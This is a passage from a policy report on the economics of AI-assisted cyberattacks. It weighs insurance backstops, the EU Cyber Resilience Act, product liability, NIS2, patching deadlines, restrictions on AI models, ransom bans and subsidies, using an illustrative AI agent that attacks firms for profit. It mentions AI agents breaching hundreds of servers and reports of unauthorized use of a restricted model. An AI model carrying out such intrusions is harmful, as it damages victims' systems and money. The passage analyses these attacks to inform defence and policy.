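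The current market supports their argument about shortages, since insurers are cutting prices to attract customers. But plentiful coverage for ordinary breaches doesn't show that insurers could pay for a disaster. Large American companies buy an average of $120 million in coverage, and Swiss Re's records show about ten losses a year larger than that. If a single attack caused hundreds of large claims, insurers' spare capacity could disappear.

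A backstop would also create moral hazard among insurers, which would have less reason to avoid insuring many customers who rely on the same product. The proposed first layer and shared payments would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. In the example, the insurer would bear less than half the cost of a failure year.

Congress has not adopted the separate program. The terrorism program expires at the end of 2027. IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization* reports that the House has voted to extend it for seven years and that a similar proposal is before the Senate. The House bill keeps the requirement that the government certify an attack as terrorism, so the program wouldn't cover most cybercrime.

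Lawmakers could attach security conditions to a backstop, for example by requiring participating insurers to check how quickly customers install urgent patches. Woods and Moore suggest that minimum standards for assessing customers could stop insurers from competing for business by asking fewer questions. Such standards would still not cover the 80 to 90 percent of small firms that have no cyber insurance.

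## Can regulation and liability restore the balance?

Laws can apply to the small firms that never buy insurance. They can also change costs for software makers, AI developers and criminals, whom insurers have little influence over. In the running example, which uses illustrative numbers, a rule would make the AI agent's attack unprofitable if it raised the cost of an attempt from $85 to above $500, cut the success rate from 5 percent to below 0.85 percent, or cut the gain from $10,000 to below $1,700.

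| Rule | Who pays first | What it changes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Product security laws and liability | Software makers | Lowers the 5% success rate |
| Security duties and patching deadlines | Organizations that run software | Lowers the success rate, raises the firm's spending |
| Limits on AI models | AI developers and their customers | Raises the $85 cost or lowers the success rate |
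| Ransom payment bans and seizures | Victims and criminals | Lowers the $10,000 gain |
| Arrests | Governments | Adds an expected penalty to the $85 cost |
| Subsidies | Taxpayers | Lowers the price of defense |

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

A common principle in the economics of law is to place the cost of an accident on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. For a flaw in widely used software, that is usually the maker. In the earlier illustration, 1,000 companies together spent $11.5 million to install one patch. If the maker could have found and fixed the flaw before release for $20,000, each dollar it saved by not doing so cost its customers almost $600. The maker has little reason to look for flaws as long as customers pay for the patching and can't tell secure products from insecure ones.

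Sometimes the customer can prevent the harm more easily than the maker. The owners of the FortiGate firewalls could have stopped the attacker with better passwords and a second login check. If the maker had to pay for break-ins like these, owners would have even less reason to take such precautions.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to companies that sell connected hardware or software in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, a maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours, send details within 72 hours, and file a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also inform affected users. These duties cover products that were already on the market by then.

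The reporting duty doesn't strictly require makers to fix the flaws they report, as Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) explain in *Get Ready*, although makers may feel more pressure to do so once regulators know about a flaw. Even a prompt warning can achieve little by itself. In the PaperCut campaign, agents broke into 440 servers in the week after the company warned its customers and released patches.

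In *Digital simplification package Cyber* (2025), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE wanted to drop the early warning and give companies 72 hours for a proper assessment. That would save some work on false alarms. But the mass attack on PaperCut's customers took only two days, so a report filed after 72 hours would have come too late to help any of them.

The Act's main duties start on December 11, 2027. Products must then ship with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and makers must fix flaws found later without delay. Where applicable, security updates must install automatically unless the user opts out, which would shorten the patch gap. Makers must provide free updates for a support period that usually lasts at least five years (Stanislavova, 2026, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever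 is higher.

Products sold before that date are exempt from the main duties unless the maker substantially modifies them. Old routers and hospital scanners will therefore stay as vulnerable as they are now, and a maker may hesitate to overhaul an old product if doing so brings it under the Act. The Act also excludes software that a firm writes only for its own use and many cloud services.

Better software also doesn't stop attacks that use stolen passwords. Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, classified 14 attacks described in American government advisories from 2024. Half began with an exploited vulnerability and half with phishing or misused credentials. If the agent's successes split the same way, a law that eliminated every software flaw would cut its success rate from 5 to 2.5 percent, and each attempt would still earn $165. The sample is small,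 and officials chose which attacks to publish. Since 2024, cheap exploits may also have increased the share of attacks that use software flaws.

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022) forecast that complying with the proposed Act would cost up to €29 billion, or 2 percent of the market's revenue, and that fewer or less harmful incidents would save €180 billion to €290 billion a year. The forecast savings look far too high, because even the lower figure is roughly equal to Lukosiute and colleagues' estimate of what businesses and public institutions lose worldwide.

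The Commission used a figure of €5.5 trillion for the yearly global cost of cybercrime, about twelve times Lukosiute and colleagues' estimate. If the forecast savings are too high by the same factor, the Act would save €15 billion to €24 billion a year. The summary doesn't specify whether companies would have to spend the €29 billion once or every year. With the lower savings, the Act would pay for itself within two years if the cost is one-time, but would lose money if it is yearly.

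Evidence about the Act's effects will come slowly. The Commission has to assess the reporting platform by September 2028 and the whole Act by December 2030.

### Suing over insecure software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for harm caused by defective software without proving that the maker was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. A maker can't exclude its liability in a contract or reduce it because a criminal carried out the attack. It can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety. If a product violates mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm, courts must presume that it is defective, so a victim's case could be much easier to prove if the maker broke the Cyber Resilience Act.

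By making flaws cheaper to find, AI may weaken one of the makers' legal defenses. A maker escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It would be hard to argue this about a flaw that an AI model can find for $20,000 or less.

But the directive does little for the firm in the example. It gives only individuals a right to compensation, and only for injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or loss of data that isn't used professionally. None of the firm's $400,000 loss from a breach is likely to qualify. The firm can still sue under national contract law, but software contracts often limit what customers can recover.

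EU countries also have to write the directive into national law, and some are late. Austria had published only a ministerial draft by mid-November, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). Earlier in the year, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* listed five countries with no known public progress, including Spain and Portugal.

In the United States, the organization that suffers a breach is usually the one sued. Several government bodies sued Change Healthcare, for example, for failing to protect patients' data. Surnow finds no clear precedent for making a software provider pay instead, even when the victim took reasonable care. The Biden administration favored holding providers liable, but the courts did not hold SolarWinds liable for a 2020 attack that spread through its software. Surnow wants the government to decide whether to treat insecure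 software like unsafe cars.

### Small firms and unpaid maintainers

Security duties cost a small developer more per customer than a large one. If keeping an app secure takes four hours a month for five years, at $72 an hour, the total is $17,280. That is less than 2 cents per copy if the app sells a million copies, but about $35 if it sells 500. Tsai (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, quotes a complaint that the five-year period restarts whenever someone buys a given version. Some small developers may raise their prices or stop selling in the EU.

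The Act is more lenient toward open-source software. It exempts projects not run for profit, including those that accept donations only to cover their costs. Foundations and companies that support open-source projects used in commercial products have lighter duties and can't be fined. The Act as first published mistakenly left them subject to the highest level of fine, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) fixed this. The correction also protects small makers from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

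Companies that build free components into products they sell remain responsible for the security of those products. From December 2027, they will have to tell a component's maintainers about any flaw they find in it and share any fix they write. This could help reduce Project Glasswing's backlog of unpatched flaws.

It could also overwhelm the maintainers with duplicate reports. If 1,000 manufacturers reported the same flaw in curl, and curl's team needed five minutes to recognize each duplicate, the team would spend 83 hours on them. Manufacturers could prevent much of this by agreeing to send one report and one tested patch.

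### Duties for organizations that run software

The EU's NIS2 directive requires medium-sized and large organizations in sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage their security risks and report serious incidents. In principle, such rules can correct organizations' tendency to underinvest in security when other people bear part of the damage. In the earlier case where deterring the agent cost the firm $25,000 more than its expected loss, a penalty of $31,000 per breach would be enough to make deterrence worthwhile.

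Frontier Economics' *Assessing the Economic Impact of EU Initiatives on Cybersecurity* estimates that NIS2 costs businesses an extra €31.2 billion a year. If the EU suffers a sixth of the worldwide business and public-sector losses that Lukosiute and colleagues estimate, NIS2 would have to prevent nearly all of the EU's losses to pay for itself. But both estimates are rough, and the comparison leaves out some of the harm to the public when a hospital or power company stops working.

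Penalties also depend on regulators finding out about breaches. Britain's older NIS Regulations require operators of essential services to report incidents that seriously disrupt those services. Ali and Hicks sent freedom of information requests to the regulators and found 30 reports of cybersecurity incidents in 2024. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which funded their research, counted 89 significant incidents in an overlapping 12-month period.

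The gap suggests that the rules miss many serious attacks, but its size is uncertain. The NCSC also counts attacks on organizations that the rules don't cover, which inflates the gap. But five of the 30 reports concerned a single breach at one supplier, so the reports describe at most 26 separate incidents.

Many reports were also late or uninformative. Of 20 reports that the Scottish government received under the regulations in 2024, 11 missed the 72-hour deadline. The health department in England recorded five ransomware attacks but had no data on how the attackers got in, so no one can tell from its records which defenses would have stopped them. A bill introduced in November 2025 proposed to extend the rules to data centers, companies that manage other firms' computers, and critical suppliers, and to require a first report within 24 hours.

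The United States has set deadlines for patching as well as reporting. A 2021 CISA directive gave federal civilian agencies two weeks by default to fix most flaws newly added to CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. Verizon's data imply that, without such a deadline, 84 percent of affected machines would still be vulnerable two weeks after a patch comes out.

Even full compliance would leave many machines exposed to a fast attacker. An agency that patched at a steady pace over the two weeks would have 64 percent of its machines unpatched on the fifth day, compared with 94 percent at the pace in Verizon's data. The two weeks also begin only when CISA lists a flaw, and by then attackers are already using it.

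Verizon's data cover organizations in general, so they can't show whether the deadline makes agencies faster. A better test would compare how quickly agencies and similar organizations fix the same flaws before and after CISA lists them. The downside of a shorter deadline is that it forces organizations to do more emergency patching.

### Limits on AI models

Governments and developers can try to keep the strongest models away from attackers. This matters most for well-defended targets that attackers can't break into with weaker models, and little for targets like the PaperCut servers, which an attacker reached with an open-weight model.

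In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The models returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. Surnow objects that the government did not clearly explain its criteria, and that the Commerce Department's abrupt order forced Anthropic to cut off access broadly.

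Thirty days is too short for most patching. Suppose defenders find a flaw on the first day and the software's maker releases a fix in 20 days, as quickly as Chrome does. If customers then install it at the rate Verizon reports, 88 percent of machines are still vulnerable on day 30. The period may be more useful for testing a model's safeguards. The 19-day withdrawal was shorter than the time even a fast maker needs to release a fix, and it took the models away from defenders as well.

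Developers can restrict a model for longer, but the benefit shrinks once open-weight models catch up, which has recently taken 4 to 7 months. Restrictions can also fail sooner, and Surnow mentions reports that people had used Mythos without authorization. Prominent security researchers complained that safeguards had made the public models nearly useless for their work.

Surnow suggests that AI companies or trusted third parties scan small and foreign firms' networks without giving those firms direct access to the model. This would keep some of the benefit of restricting access while reducing the harm to defenders.

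The Chinese company Moonshot tried a different approach, removing material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so attackers still got a much better tool.

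A similar proportional fall in the agent's success rate would cut its expected profit per attempt from $415 to about $360. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the missing skills back in. Removing knowledge from a model takes it away from defenders too, whereas a developer who restricts access to the model can still give access to some defenders.

Making AI developers liable for attacks would give them a stronger reason to prevent misuse. American law hasn't settled whether they are already liable, according to Surnow, who notes that Anthropic faced no repercussions for the espionage campaign that used Claude in 2025. Developers of open-weight models would have a harder time preventing misuse, because they can't watch how people use the models or shut down an attacker's account.

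### Cutting what attackers earn

As attempts become cheaper, raising their cost or lowering their chance of success does less to deter an attacker who can keep trying. The table shows the attacker's average profit from one firm, *G* − *c*/*p*, if they try until an attempt succeeds. The lower price is AISI's figure for a long run with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

| Illustrative change | Profit at $85 per attempt | Profit at $1.19 per attempt |
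|---|---|---|
| None | $8,300 | $9,976 |
| Each attempt costs three times as much | $4,900 | $9,929 |
| Success rate falls by two-thirds | $4,900 | $9,929 |
| Gain falls by two-thirds | $1,633 | $3,310 |

Because each attempt costs only $1.19, the attacker can make up for a lower success rate by trying more often, but not for a lower gain from the firm. The table exaggerates this difference because it treats attempts as independent and ignores detection. A fix that closes the attacker's only way in works no matter how cheap the attempts are.

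A smaller gain doesn't stop cheap attacks entirely either. At $1.19 per attempt, attacking the firm is profitable as long as a success brings in more than $24. But attackers also spend time managing victims and laundering money, so some of them may do something else if the gain is smaller.

Banning ransom payments is the most direct way to reduce attackers' gain. In 2025, Britain's Home Office proposed a ban for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, along with wider reporting of ransomware. According to Ali and Hicks, 63 percent of respondents to the consultation supported mandatory reporting for the whole economy. North Carolina and Florida had already banned payments by many public bodies. These bans cover too few victims to show what a general ban would do, since attackers who work worldwide have little reason to consider them.

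A ban on ransom payments hurts victims who would have recovered faster by paying. In the earlier example, a breach cost the firm $370,000 if it paid the ransom and $400,000 if it didn't. At those costs, a ban would lower victims' total costs only if it reduced the number of breaches by more than 7.5 percent. Breaches might not fall that much if victims paid secretly or attackers turned to selling stolen data. A ban also would not have prevented the Binance theft, in which the thieves took the money themselves.

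Investigators can also seize money after criminals receive it. In 2021, the US Justice Department recovered about $2.3 million of the $4.4 million ransom that Colonial Pipeline paid. Governments and companies froze 43 percent of the money stolen from Binance. A 43 percent loss would cut the agent's expected profit per attempt in the example from $415 to $200. But a criminal who takes $10,000 attracts far less attention and would probably keep a larger share.

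Police operations may have reduced ransom payments. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated in February 2025 that payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. An international police operation disrupted LockBit, one of the largest ransomware groups, in early 2024. The timing fits, but better backups or a growing reluctance to pay could explain part of the fall.

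Automation makes the threat of arrest a weaker deterrent. Suppose an arrest costs a criminal the equivalent of $200,000. At the example's profit of $415 per attempt, an operator who made 2,165 attempts, the number in the PaperCut logs, would expect to earn almost $900,000. The operator would still profit even if arrest were certain, unless the police also seized the money. Automation does make each arrest more useful, because stopping one person can now stop hundreds of agents. But police can't easily arrest people in countries that won't extradite them.

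### Paying for shared defenses

Subsidies can pay for security work that benefits many people but that no single firm would buy. At the start of November, about 4,460 of the open-source flaws reported through Anthropic's program had no known patch. If we assume for illustration that each takes 20 hours to fix, clearing the backlog would take 43 engineers about a year and cost $6.4 million. Employing two permanent engineers for each of the 1,000 most important open-source projects would cost $300 million a year, about 0.1 percent of what Gartner expects the world to spend on security in 2026.

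Finding engineers may be harder than finding the money, because a new engineer needs time to learn a project's code. Companies that use the software might also contribute less if the government paid. The government could avoid this by matching their contributions.

Helping small organizations would cost more because there are so many of them. If one engineer using AI tools could look after 50 organizations, the service would cost $3,000 a year per organization. Covering 100,000 schools, clinics and local utilities would cost $300 million a year, and covering a million small firms would cost $3 billion a year.

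The value of the service depends on what a breach costs. At the Cyentia Institute's median loss of $357,000 for firms with revenue under $100 million, the service pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a breach by 0.84 percentage points. At the British survey's average of $10,700, it would have to lower that chance by 28 points, which is more than most small firms could gain. The case for public money is therefore strongest for organizations such as hospitals and water suppliers, where much of the harm from a breach falls on people who had no say in their security.
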